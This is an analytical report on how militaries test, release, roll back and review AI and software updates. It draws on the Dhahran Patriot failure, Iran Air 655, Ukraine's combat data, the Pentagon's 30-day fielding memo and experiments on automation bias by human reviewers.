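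Warren said Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's test office would lead to service members' deaths and called on him to reverse them. In October 2025, she and Representative Donald Norcross, a fellow Democrat, warned that weakening the office was "dangerous" and put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

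*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, measures part of the effect of the cuts. The office had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 the next month and 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, and the auditors say that several factors contributed to this. If the office still oversees 173 programmes, each civilian position now covers nearly four, compared with three before the cuts.

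These figures do not show that any particular test got worse. The services still run their own tests, and some of the functions the office lost may have been redundant. But a shorter list means that fewer programmes get a check from outside the service that wants the weapon. GAO asked whether explicit requirements are needed for the office to oversee classified programmes and those on a faster purchasing route, both of which could include AI. Military Times reports that Maven became an official programme of record in March 2026, with the aim of spreading it to every service by September.

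The auditors also asked whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data, because the office relies on one that a contractor manages. For software that changes every few months, that store matters as much as staff numbers, because testers can only find out what an update has broken if they still have the cases that the previous version got right.

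## Deciding how quickly to release a correction

While testers examine a correction, the force usually keeps using the version with the known fault. A longer test makes a bad release less likely but gives the original error more time to recur. In the 1991 Gulf War, 28 American soldiers died while a correction the Army had already written was on its way to them.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

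The US Army first built the Patriot missile system to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, where crews would move it often and run it for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf War, batteries stayed in place in Saudi Arabia and Israel to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about five times the speed of sound. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit for Congress, explains why one battery failed.

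When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and searched only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer converted the count into seconds with a precision of only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, so every tick added an error of about a ten-millionth of a second. After an hour the error had grown to 0.0034 seconds, which shifted the range gate by about 7 metres. After 100 hours it was 0.34 seconds, which shifted the range gate by 687 metres.

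On 11 February 1991, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of continuous running. American commanders had no such recordings because they feared that data recorders might shut down their batteries. Army officials thought the Israelis' long running times were unusual, but they confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February.

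Officials did not work out how long a battery could run before it stopped being useful. The shift in the range gate grew in proportion to running time, so a 20 per cent shift after eight hours meant a 50 per cent shift after 20 hours, at which point the system could no longer track a Scud. On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming. The message did not specify how many hours were too long, because officials assumed no crew would run a battery long enough for it to fail.

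On 25 February, a battery protecting the air base at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud approached. The battery did not engage the missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

The Army had taken five days to produce the correction and ten to deliver it. Officials blamed the delivery time on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. Saving two days at either stage might have been enough. The quickest remedy was to turn the battery off and on, which needed no new software, took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Three restarts a day would have kept the shift to about 20 per cent and put the battery out of action for less than five minutes in total. The office could have sent crews this instruction within a day or so of receiving the Israeli data. With its clock reset, the battery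 could have fired at the Scud, though it might still have missed.

The Dhahran failure is a strong argument for releasing corrections quickly, partly because the fault was so simple. The Army knew the cause, and auditors could later check the correction by redoing the calculations, which nobody can do for a retrained model. Even so, each of the Army's six changes to the Patriot's software during the conflict temporarily reduced protection, because installing it shut a battery down for at least one to two hours.

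### Combat data in Ukraine

A correction can also arrive too late because the enemy has changed his methods again. If an enemy alters his camouflage every six weeks, and developers need four weeks to collect pictures, retrain a model and release it, each new version is useful for only two weeks. Cutting the developers' four weeks to two would make each version useful for four weeks, but adding a two-week test to the original four would delay its release until the camouflage changed again. Jamming can also make a model outdated if it breaks up the video, because the model may have learned from clear pictures.

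Ukraine has tried to shorten this cycle by giving developers data from the front. In January 2026 its defence-technology cluster, Brave1, opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment for training and testing AI models. According to Digital State's *Ukraine launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir*, the Dataroom uses Palantir's software, and Ukrainian developers must pass a security check for access. The data can include vehicles that would be hard to find in an ordinary collection. Resilience Media mentions "turtle tanks", which carry an improvised metal shell, and camouflaged launchers for Russia's Lancet attack drones.

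Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that Ukraine opened its battlefield data to allies in March, letting outsiders train models on constantly updated data without receiving sensitive information. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine had millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* quotes him as saying that Ukraine already uses the same data to train the models that detect ground and air targets in Delta, its battlefield-management system. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that by June the allies' portal offered more than two million hours of drone footage and was growing by over five terabytes a day.

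These figures measure only the amount of data, not its effect on the models. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* credits real combat data with significantly better target recognition and faster responses. That is plausible, since the collection covers different weather, times of day and sensors, but the ministry helped to create the Dataroom and has an interest in its success. To measure the effect, developers could train one model with the data and one without it, then compare the two on footage recorded after both were finished.

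CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* puts the front-line innovation cycle at months, or sometimes weeks. This covers defence technology in general, including drone frames and radios as well as AI models, so it does not show how long it takes to retrain a detector, test it and send it to the units that use it.

Two months after the Dataroom opened, the Aero Center's director estimated that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets on his front. His estimate is unusually frank, because companies have little reason to publicise their failures. It doesn't contradict the ministry, since recognition can improve a good deal and still be poor against hidden vehicles.

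### The same update everywhere

One reason to delay a correction is the risk of regressions. In air defence, for example, a quick fix can move the danger from one group to another. A change that made Patriots fire more readily might protect a barracks but endanger friendly aircraft, some of which Patriots shot down in 2003.

The harm is greater if every unit receives the same bad version on the same day. Suppose ten headquarters each use a separately developed model, and each model has an unrelated 10 per cent chance of a serious fault after an update. All ten will fail together about once in ten billion updates. If they share one model, they will all fail together one time in ten. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but with separate models, most headquarters would probably still be working, and comparing their results with the others' would show that something was wrong.

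Sharing data can weaken this protection even if developers write separate software. If 100 companies train on the same wrongly labelled pictures, their products may all make the same mistake, and an enemy who discovers it can exploit it along the whole front. Separate models also create more work, because engineers may have to find and correct the same fault ten times, whereas a good fix to a single shared model corrects the fault everywhere at once.

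### The Pentagon's 30-day target

American policy now favours speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

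Hegseth told the Pentagon's digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers to put the latest models into service within 30 days of public release. This was to be a primary criterion for buying models. He also ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by law. Much of the Pentagon's testing policy consists of its own directives and manuals, so the board could presumably waive it.

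The memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth saw testing itself as one of the obstacles, although a reader could take the passage as an order to remove obstacles to testing.

His reasoning partly resembles Ukraine's. Commercial models improve quickly, so an old one may keep making errors that a newer one would avoid. He wanted developers to give operators software, hear from them within days, and send out updates before the enemy could adapt. He required systems with replaceable parts so that the military could install new components quickly. This design should also make it easier to remove a bad model and restore the previous one.

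Browne and Bailey argued for thorough testing, and Senator Warren warned about cuts to the test office. Both positions contradict the memorandum's central claim, although they date from 2025 and so were not replies to it.

Another objection is that the Pentagon didn't ask for an error rate. Hegseth asked for figures on how fast systems enter service, how long operations take, how much people use the systems, and how they affect missions. Only the last could include an error rate. Whether a project keeps its funding will depend largely on the figures for use and mission effect, so a project leader who delays a release to look for regressions could easily seem to be failing.

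The military can do serious testing within the 30-day target if it has already established the truth about the test sites. Doing that for 3,000 sites takes 9,000 hours, which would occupy 38 people for eight hours a day throughout the 30 days. Once that work is done, the military can run each new model on the same sites in a few hours. It must keep suppliers from seeing the test sites and replace old ones as the war changes.

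### When a five-day test is worth the wait

The memorandum compares the risk of slowness with the risk of error without quantifying either. Which risk is greater depends on the system and the change. In a hypothetical case, a system makes 200 recommendations a day, of which 2 per cent, or four, are wrong. Developers offer a fix that has a 90 per cent chance of halving the errors to two a day and a 10 per cent chance of raising them to 20. A five-day test would show whether the fix is bad.

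Waiting for the test means living with two avoidable errors a day for five days if the fix is good. The expected cost is

0.9 × 2 × 5 = 9 errors.

A bad fix would add 16 errors a day until someone noticed and removed it. If that takes ten days, the test avoids an expected

0.1 × 16 × 10 = 16 errors,

so it is worth the wait. If it takes three days, the test avoids only 0.1 × 16 × 3 = 4.8 errors, and the force should release the fix at once. The two choices are equal when a bad fix would stay in use for about 5.6 days.

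That period lasts until the last user has stopped using the bad version. If staff notice the problem in three days but need five more to restore the old version everywhere, the bad fix is in use for eight days. The test then prevents 12.8 errors and is worth doing after all. An army that needs ten days to deliver software, as the Americans did at Dhahran, therefore has good reason to test it first.

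The chance that the fix is bad is harder to estimate, but it strongly affects whether the test is worthwhile. At 5 per cent, the test is worthwhile only if a bad fix would stay in use for at least about 12 days, but at 20 per cent, two and a half days is enough. A force can estimate the chance from its own history, for example by counting how many of its last 40 updates it had to withdraw. The risk also depends on the kind of change. Correcting one entry in a target database is unlikely to damage anything else. Adding a warning, as Palantir reportedly did to Maven after Minab, may waste analysts' time without changing the existing recommendations, whereas retraining can change any of them.

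Tests also miss some bad fixes. If the five-day test would catch only half of all bad fixes, it would prevent eight errors in the ten-day case instead of 16. The delay for testing adds nine errors, so the test would no longer be worth running.

Most forces would struggle to notice a bad release within three days. The American military took 19 days to acknowledge its mistake in Kabul, and its records from Iraq missed about 97 per cent of the strikes that killed civilians. If a force records only 3 per cent of its errors, a rise from four errors a day to 20 would increase recorded errors from about one every eight days to about three every five days. Staff could take weeks to be sure that the software was responsible, even if every inquiry finished on the day it began.

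Checking a random sample is much quicker. If analysts check 20 of each day's 200 recommendations, then after three days they should find about six errors in 60 with the bad version and about one with the old. An alarm set at four errors would catch the bad version 86 per cent of the time, and would go off by mistake 3 per cent of the time if the new version were no better than the old one. At three hours a check, this takes about eight full-time analysts, and a force that wants to release software quickly has to provide them.

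The calculation weights all errors equally, and it counts wrong recommendations rather than wrong strikes. If the bad version recommends ambulances as targets, a commander might reasonably count each of those errors as equal to 10 or 100 others, which would justify a much longer wait for the test.

### Releasing in stages and turning back

A force can also give the new version to some users before the rest. In the same example, one headquarters that handles 20 of the 200 daily recommendations could use it for three days while analysts check every result. If the fix is good, everyone gets it on the fourth day. The table compares the errors over ten days, assuming that three days of checking always reveals a bad fix.

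| Choice | Errors if the fix is good | Errors if the fix is bad | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Release to everyone; a bad fix stays in use for ten days | 20 | 200 | 38 |
| Release to everyone; restore the old version after three days if the fix is bad | 20 | 88 | 26.8 |
| Test for five days, then release if the fix is good | 30 | 40 | 31 |
| Release to one headquarters for three days, then to everyone if the fix is good | 25.4 | 44.8 | 27.3 |

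The staged release needs the same 20 checks a day as the quick release to everyone. It causes only about half an error more on average, and about half as many errors if the fix is bad. Choosing the headquarters for the trial is difficult. Commanders may prefer a quiet sector, where a mistake would do less harm, but good results there may be a poor guide to how the fix would work in a busy one. The civilians in the chosen sector also bear the risk of the trial for everyone else.

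Developers can avoid that risk by running both versions on the day's data while showing staff only the old version's recommendations. When the two disagree, analysts find out which is right. This delays the release about as long as an ordinary test would, but it uses current cases. It misses errors that both versions make. For example, if the vegetable market is still listed in the target database as an ammunition depot, both may recommend striking it. The method also can't show how analysts will react to the new version.

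Restricting the old version may help sooner than any of these. If half of its errors come from 20 of the 200 daily cases, such as sites with very old database entries, commanders can send those 20 to analysts. This could halve the errors on the first day, as much as a good fix would, without new software. The restarts at Dhahran would have been such a restriction, since they would have limited how long a battery ran without a break. But this only works if someone knows where the errors are concentrated and the analysts have time for the extra cases.

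A complete pause prevents all the software's errors, but people must then make the decisions or postpone them. If staff can handle 50 cases a day by hand and get 3 per cent wrong, they will make 1.5 errors a day instead of four, and 150 cases will wait. A decision about a fixed depot can usually wait a few days, but pausing an air-defence battery leaves the people it protects exposed.

If a new version turns out to be bad, engineers usually restore the old one, which they call rolling back. This is possible only if the force has kept every part of the old version. Staff should practise the switch. They should also keep corrections to the target database separate from the software, because a rollback that restores an old copy of the database could put the market back on the target list. After a rollback, planners have to withdraw any strike lists that the bad version helped to produce.

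The last precaution is to give each approval an expiry date. If the enemy changes camouflage every six weeks, the approval might last six weeks. Temporary restrictions also need an expiry date, or analysts may still be checking the same 20 cases by hand long after a good fix has arrived. Commanders have to decide in advance what happens when the date passes. A target-recommendation system could go back to manual review, but an air-defence system should not switch itself off during an attack.

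### Southern Command's pause

In 2026 US Southern Command stopped its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific to review how it identified targets. It had begun the strikes in September 2025, claiming that the boats carried drugs, and had killed at least 221 people by the time it stopped. No public evidence establishes that AI helped to identify the boats, but a force could pause an AI system in much the same way.

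The last strike before the pause took place on 21 June. A month later, CNN's *US military hasn't blown up an alleged drug boat in a month* (Winkie and Lybrand, 2026) reported that the reason was unclear. The inspector general who leads oversight of the operation later explained the pause in a quarterly report to Congress. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade* quotes the report as saying that the command paused to "evaluate strike procedures" and to concentrate on helping Venezuela after an earthquake. The command then issued revised guidance to improve the positive identification of vessels before an attack.

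The strikes resumed on 23 August, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The earthquake relief fell in the same nine weeks as the review, so it is impossible to tell how much of that time the review needed. Southern Command refused to tell The Daily Beast what it had changed, citing operational security, and did not answer when asked whether concern about innocent people had prompted the review.

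Later events don't show whether identification improved. Bureaucracy Times' *U.S. Sunk Suspected Trafficking Boats* (2026) counts four strikes and 13 deaths between the end of the pause and the end of September, about half the earlier rate of strikes. Stricter identification might explain the difference, but so might fewer boats at sea or the command's growing use of interceptions, in which its forces remove the crew before sinking a vessel. The command said that intelligence had confirmed each boat's part in trafficking, but it did not publish the evidence or name the dead. The inspector general's report also relied on information from government agencies that the inspector general generally had not verified.

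In May, before the pause, the Pentagon's inspector general began evaluating whether the command had followed the military's six-phase targeting cycle, according to Military Times' *Pentagon watchdog evaluating US military’s strikes on alleged drug boats* (2026). No public evidence shows that the evaluation led to the pause. Newsday notes that the evaluation does not cover the legality of the strikes. Better identification would not resolve the objections of legal experts who regard the strikes as extrajudicial killings even when the boats carry drugs.

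This pause was probably much less harmful than switching off a Patriot battery under attack. Law enforcement officials told Winkie and Lybrand that they were unsure whether the strikes had any lasting effect on the drug trade, and the head of Southern Command had told Congress in March that "boat strikes aren't the answer". The Coast Guard could also stop suspected boats without destroying them.

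Interceptions leave more room than strikes to correct a mistake, because a court can still release the people who were captured. In September, American forces removed the crews of two vessels that they believed were refuelling stations for traffickers, sank the vessels, and handed the crews to Ecuador. Bureaucracy Times reports that a judge released 28 crew members the day after they arrived, because prosecutors had not shown evidence of a crime. His decision did not settle whether the vessels had served traffickers, and that may be hard to establish now that they have been sunk.

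## Keeping human reviewers able to reject a recommendation

The Ecuadorian judge could release 28 people because prosecutors had to show him evidence and he had the authority to reject their case. The analyst who approved the strike on the vegetable market, by contrast, had less than two and a half minutes, and nothing on his screen contradicted the outdated database entry.

To catch the error, he needed more time and evidence from outside the database, such as a new picture or a phone call to someone in the town. He also needed to know where the software tends to go wrong, because nobody can check everything with equal care. And he needed the authority to refuse without first proving that the compound was a market. Extra time is little help to an analyst who can only reread the same entry, and even a new picture won't help much if his commander will overrule him.

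Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. It can lead to an error of commission, which is acting on wrong advice, or an error of omission, which is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Staff who expected Maven to flag old records before the Minab strike may have made an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice that is better than one's own judgement.

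### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas airport, which Iran's air force also used, and flew towards the ship. The cruiser's Aegis system, which combines radar and other sensors with computers and displays, tracked the aircraft accurately. Captain William Rogers decided to fire about seven minutes after the ship first detected the airliner. Two missiles destroyed it and killed all 290 people on board.

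The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) explains how the crew of the USS Vincennes came to believe that an F-14 was attacking them. An operator picked up a type of identification signal that Iranian F-14s used. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the equipment kept receiving signals from that area until someone changed its range setting by hand. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 identification.

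In about the last half minute before Rogers decided, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Medical specialists who advised the investigation thought stress and expectation could have led the crew member to reject data that didn't fit an attack. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the report without looking. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude in real time.

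Three other crew members believed that the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that it was unclear whether they had reached this conclusion independently. If they believed it only because they had heard the first man's reports, their agreement added no evidence.

Rogers had the authority to refuse, and minutes earlier he had rejected his adviser's request to fire at a range of 20 miles because no electronic signals confirmed the threat. But General George Crist, the head of Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was closing on the ship and had not answered any warnings.

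Aegis supplied an accurate altitude for the aircraft, and people had to notice it and work out what it meant. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this identification. But Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

Crowe therefore recommended that the large screen show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that it separate vital data from everything else. He also wanted a senior air-defence officer to confirm reports that could change the captain's decision. Crist suggested a programme to test how stress affects crews. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

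The false report also reached the public. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate", Crowe first said the aircraft was diving outside its normal air corridor, but the investigation found it was climbing inside the corridor. Investigators could tell the aircraft was climbing because the ship had recorded its sensor data, which contradicted the crew's memories.

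### Two allied aircraft over Iraq

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer made the identification error. In March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British fighter and an American one, killing three crew members, after the system classified one as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

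Of the Patriots' 11 engagements, nine were against Iraqi missiles and two, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The US Army Research Laboratory called this rate unacceptable and reviewed how the crews had worked with the system.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, found several failures. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries had weak links to other units and could be "very much alone". Patriot also ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

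The board accepted that automatic operation would be necessary against a heavy missile attack. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile the Patriots engaged. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. Operators trained to trust the software would have no reason to look for other evidence before firing unless they knew how often its alarms could be wrong.

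Training had also weakened the operators' ability to check the system's recommendations. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of all aircraft. That emphasis is understandable, since a Scud missile had killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran in 1991.

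The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to the identification system and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army was reportedly already speeding up work on a system for tracking friendly forces. The board expected Patriot to turn gradually into MEADS, a better-connected successor, by about 2015, but the United States later decided not to buy it.

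In 2017, many years after the shootings, a psychologist who had first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s was still warning, in a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, that human aspects are often the hardest part of automation to resolve. More control does not help an operator who has only a few seconds and no second source, because he can do little except guess. Rejecting a recommendation is also more dangerous in air defence than in a strike on a fixed site, because an incoming missile leaves no time to check again.

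### Random advice about whom to kill

Official inquiries describe rare disasters in detail but cannot show how often people accept bad advice. Experiments can measure this by giving many people advice that the researchers know to be wrong. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone strikes, one with 135 students and the other with 423 American adults online.

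Participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two thirds of a second each. A symbol on each picture marked it as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as containing enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

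Although the robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, they changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where it disagreed with them in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent for initial answers to 53.8 per cent after a disagreement in the first experiment, and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, worse than chance, in the second.

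The participants were not necessarily careless, since they had only a faint memory of the symbol and nothing else to check. Those who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to change it. Nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right, so they could not discover that the advice was random. Reviewers who rarely learn what a strike hit have the same difficulty telling whether the recommendations they receive are reliable.

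Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a machine's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. But participants in these experiments recorded their own answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it. Answering first is therefore unlikely to be enough unless reviewers can also go back to the evidence when the machine disagrees.

### Experience with AI and military training

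*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether experience with AI changes how much people rely on it. The study asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then received advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer.

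When given AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answers an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity may make people too trusting, although some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The 16 per cent estimate is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both of the study's factual questions about AI correctly.

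In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared their results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a picture guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the civilians did so in 9 per cent. For trials with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the civilians.

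Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in 44 to 45 per cent of trials, which would mean that people ignore good advice much more often than they follow bad advice. This figure is probably too high, because the comparison seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 trials. The comparison has 516.

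The lower rate of following wrong advice is encouraging, but the study does not establish that military training caused it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against 52 per cent for the civilians, and they took part three years later. They were also students, not analysts who had worked with one system for months.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, relied on what participants said about their decisions. Participants often questioned a machine's moral authority, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people may not notice how much advice has influenced them. Holbrook and colleagues measured that influence more directly by counting changed answers.

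### How a command post differs

These tasks most resemble air defence, where a crew has seconds or minutes to identify an aircraft. They are less like reviewing a building as a target, which can involve several people, a lawyer and an intelligence file. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend their task to model real military procedures, and they call for tests with trained personnel.

The results could overstate or understate the problem. A real analyst may be able to request a new picture, which should make him less dependent on the software. But he may also have worked ten hours under a commander who wants the list finished. In the experiments the advice was wrong about half the time, while a useful targeting system might be wrong in one case in 50. Rare errors are easy to miss because a reviewer who has just accepted 49 correct recommendations has little reason to expect the next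 to be wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more such mistakes with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

None of these experiments measured errors of omission, in which a person misses a danger that the machine failed to mention. Participants received a recommendation and decided whether to follow it. At Minab, staff reportedly expected a warning that never came, so an experiment on omissions may be the most relevant one. Researchers could give analysts a file with an outdated entry and no alert, then count how many ask for a recent picture.

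### When a more accurate update lets more errors through

Reviewers who work with a system for months learn where it goes wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) shows why an update can make this knowledge misleading. The new version may be more accurate overall but make mistakes in cases where users have learned to trust the old one.

Suppose a detector makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, 40 of them on vehicles under trees. Analysts know this, so they check those cases carefully and catch 90 per cent of the errors there. Elsewhere they look quickly and catch 10 per cent. They miss 13 errors in total, four under trees and nine elsewhere.

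An update then cuts the software's errors to 30, of which five involve trees and 25 involve vehicles filmed at dusk. If the analysts keep their old habits, about 23 errors will get through. That is ten more than before the update, even though the software makes 20 fewer errors and the analysts trust it no more than they did. If someone tells the analysts about the change and they move their careful checks to the dusk pictures, only about seven errors will get through.

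Bansal and colleagues tested updates in three high-stakes fields and found that ordinary training does not produce compatible ones. They propose adding a penalty for new errors:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty for errors the old version did not make

Developers choose the number λ to set how much weight the penalty gives to preserving what users have learned. Suppose one possible update makes 30 errors, of which 20 are new, and another makes 36, of which five are new. If every error counts as one and λ is zero, the first update has the lower penalty, 30 against 36. If λ is one, each new error is counted a second time, and the second update has the lower penalty, 41 against 50. Developers should decide with the people who use the system whether keeping it familiar is worth six more errors.

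*Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, a 2020 follow-up study, fits updates to individual users to improve this trade-off, but the reported gains varied widely between users. Personalized versions could also cause new confusion in a headquarters, where analysts change shifts and review one another's work, because two people might receive different recommendations for the same site.

Telling everyone what has changed is usually simpler. At each release, users should see cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They should also learn where the software has improved, so they can stop spending time on old faults. They need to know if detections scoring above 0.8, which used to be right 90 per cent of the time, are now right 75 per cent of the time. The release notice should list the conditions that testers did not cover and the checks that the software does not make, such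 as comparing a database entry with a recent picture. Before their first shift with the new version, analysts could practise on 20 cases that include its typical errors.

A general assurance that a system has been tested is much less useful to reviewers than its error rate. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still in testing. The civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had chosen at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate. The cadets would have needed to know its error rate to judge it properly.

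### Twenty reviewers and 1,000 targets

Even well-informed reviewers need time. The United States announced that it had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The number of people who reviewed them is not public. If 20 people, as many as in the targeting cell at XVIII Airborne Corps, had worked all 24 hours without a break, they would have had an average of 28.8 minutes of one person's time for each target.

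Nobody can review targets for 24 hours without a break. The table shows more realistic arrangements for the same 20 people.

| Arrangement | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| Everyone works 24 hours without a break | 28.8 minutes |
| Everyone works one eight-hour shift | 9.6 minutes |
| Eight-hour shifts, with two reviewers for each target | 4.8 minutes from each reviewer |
| Eight-hour shifts, with 800 targets reviewed earlier and rechecked for five minutes each | 28 minutes for each of the other 200 |

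The last row is closest to what armed forces do, because they prepare part of a target list before a war begins. Dividing the first day's hours by the first day's targets therefore understates the time available per target. But the extra time helps only if someone uses it to question the entries. Analysts had looked at the school in Minab several times, and its entry was still wrong.

Adding a second reviewer halves the time each reviewer has. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, and one reviewer with 28.8 minutes catches 70 per cent of them, so six get through. With only 14.4 minutes, each of two reviewers might catch only half. If their misses are unrelated, about five of the 20 will get past both, but if they miss the same ones, ten will get through, four more than with one reviewer.

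Reviewers who talk to each other are more likely to miss the same errors. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) cites a 2011 study that found social influence makes people's judgements less varied and can make a group less accurate. A second reviewer should therefore record a decision before seeing the first reviewer's, although the crew of the Vincennes had no time to do this.

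Checking a second source can be a better use of the same time. Obtaining and studying a new satellite picture might take one reviewer 20 of the 28.8 minutes, leaving 8.8 for everything else. But if the picture raises the share of errors caught to 80 per cent, only four wrong targets will get through. These catch rates are invented, but a force could measure its own in an exercise by giving reviewers files with known errors.

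### Whether software frees time for checking

Defenders of decision-support software argue that it can give reviewers more time. Pfaff describes how AI moves people from assembling a picture of the battlefield to judging what it means. Suppose a reviewer has 9.6 minutes for each target and spends six collecting documents, which leaves 3.6 for judgement. If software collects the documents in one minute, the reviewer has 8.6 minutes for judgement, more than twice as long.

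If commanders use the saved time to strike 2,000 targets instead of 1,000, each target gets 4.8 minutes, of which 3.8 remain for judgement, hardly more than before the software arrived. The reported Iranian campaign went much faster than earlier ones, but the published figures do not show how the military divided the saved time between checking targets and adding more. Reports from Gaza of reviews lasting about 20 seconds suggest that all of the saved time can go to adding targets, although Kahn and colleagues consider that account probably incorrect.

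Reviewers also have to use the extra time to actually check recommendations. In *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), published by Global Security Review, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an officer who works with AI, rejects the claim that machines now choose targets alone. He writes that analysts, lawyers and commanders still review targets, but he worries that they may increasingly confirm a model's logic instead of challenging it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 went further, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

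### Authority to refuse

Nearly 60 governments have endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. But training cannot help much if the rules punish caution. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures may instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. In that case, the fault lies with senior officers rather than the reviewer's psychology.

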